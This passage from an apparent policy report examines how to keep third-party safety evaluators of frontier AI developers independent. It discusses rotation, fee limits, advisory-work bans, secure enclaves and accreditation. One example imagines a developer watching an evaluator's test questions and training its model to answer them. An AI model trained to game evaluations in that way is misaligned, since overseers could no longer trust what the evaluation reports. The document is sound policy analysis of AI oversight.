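| Mandatory rotation | Evaluators grow too close to a client | New evaluators must learn the developer's systems | Three former SEC chairmen, for financial audit |
| Several evaluators per developer | One evaluator misses or hides a flaw | Uses more scarce staff | AI Evaluator Forum |
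| Published terms and findings | Readers can't tell what an evaluator checked | Disputes over confidential material | GovAI and ISED |
| Accreditation | Anyone can set up as an evaluator | Makes entry harder for new firms | Desai; Brundage and colleagues |
| Public inspection | Readers can't see careless or dishonest work | Needs a law, money and expert staff | Brundage and colleagues |

Mandatory rotation is the least attractive of these for frontier models. Duflo and colleagues report that three former chairmen of the SEC supported it for American audit firms in 2002, but Congress required firms to rotate only the partner in charge. If an evaluator needs four months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, it would spend a third of a one-year assignment learning, compared with about 7 per cent of a five-year one. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where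 an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

Rotating people gradually would avoid most of this waste. An evaluator could replace its team leader every three years and keep the rest of the team in place. The firm would still have financial reasons to please the developer, so rotation is no substitute for changing who pays.

### Are there enough evaluators?

The shortage of qualified people is a serious objection to most strict rules. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. If every developer needed three separate teams, and nobody who had recently worked for a developer could join one, some teams would probably be filled with people who didn't know what to look for.

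The rules can let evaluation teams bring in outside expertise without giving up independence. Former employees of developers could advise an evaluation team but not lead it. Academic researchers could take short assignments after some extra training. A large firm could manage a project and hire specialists for the difficult tests, provided it couldn't rewrite their conclusions. Apollo Research already keeps anyone it considers to have a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

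Some rules from accounting need to change because there are so few developers. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An evaluator that worked only for the Accord's six signatories and earned the same from each would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each one, so it would have to find other customers or break the rule. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit. A payment pool would work better, since no single developer would control the evaluator's income.

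A ban on advisory work would further reduce the supply of evaluators, but it needn't exclude any firm from the whole market. Accenture could evaluate a developer whose models it didn't sell. The same rule should apply to specialists. Apollo, which offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, shouldn't judge the monitoring of a developer that has bought the tool.

### Can developers let more people in safely?

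Each new evaluator could leak a developer's secrets or lose a laptop, and developers are right to worry about this, especially when model weights are involved. But embedding evaluators at the developer may be safer than sending material out, and GovAI argues that it allows deeper access under stronger security controls. Developers can give evaluators monitored computers, keep the most sensitive records on site and let each person see only what their task requires.

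Evaluators need protection from developers too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator lacks privacy. If the developer Brackley could watch an evaluator type its test questions, it could train its model, Wren, to answer them, and the evaluator might never know why Wren had improved.

Software can partly protect both sides. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run an evaluator's test on a developer's model without showing either party the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Enclaves also can't replace what evaluators learn by talking to engineers, such as that a monitor failed last month.

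### Who should write the standards?

Experienced evaluators understand the work best, but they can write standards that suit themselves. A consultancy might demand insurance that no small laboratory could afford. Specialists might ban commercial relationships that their larger competitors depend on. AI developers might favour standards they already meet.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board of an inspection body include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also suggest funding the body from several sources and letting more than one government appoint and remove board members. This could make it harder for one administration to weaken the body, as happened with the PCAOB, though governments might struggle to agree on the appointments.

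*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a similar spread of funding for the evaluators themselves. They would be nonprofits funded by companies, governments and outside donors, with none dependent on a single source. Mixed funding wouldn't stop a developer from denying access, but it would let an evaluator criticise one funder without having to close.

### Which rules work if only a few firms remain?

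Some remedies depend on having several qualified evaluators. With only two firms, random assignment gives a developer an even chance of getting either one, and a conflict of interest at one leaves only the other. Forced rotation could move a developer to a less competent firm. If the two firms checked each other's work, each might be lenient in the hope of similar treatment.

Back-checks can still work if a government does them. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and doesn't need developers' fees. It could repeat part of a dominant firm's evaluation, but developers now cooperate voluntarily, so it would need a legal right of access to do this reliably.

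Fixed fees, bans on advisory work and public inspection also work in a concentrated market. An inspector who found bad work could suspend the team responsible and let the rest of the firm continue, as Mozilla did when it rejected audits from one EY office. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but they add that even very concentrated American markets haven't produced consistently reliable reports without oversight.

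Accreditation needs more care, because a costly licence could drive out the small evaluators that might challenge a dominant firm. Licence fees could rise with the size of the evaluator, and a laboratory that studies only biological risks could qualify for that subject alone.

Published terms and findings matter more as the number of evaluators shrinks, because outside researchers may be the only people left to question a report. Anthropic and OpenAI could improve these terms without a new law or regulator. Their contracts could limit redactions to specific kinds of secret and let an outside arbitrator settle disputes over what qualifies.
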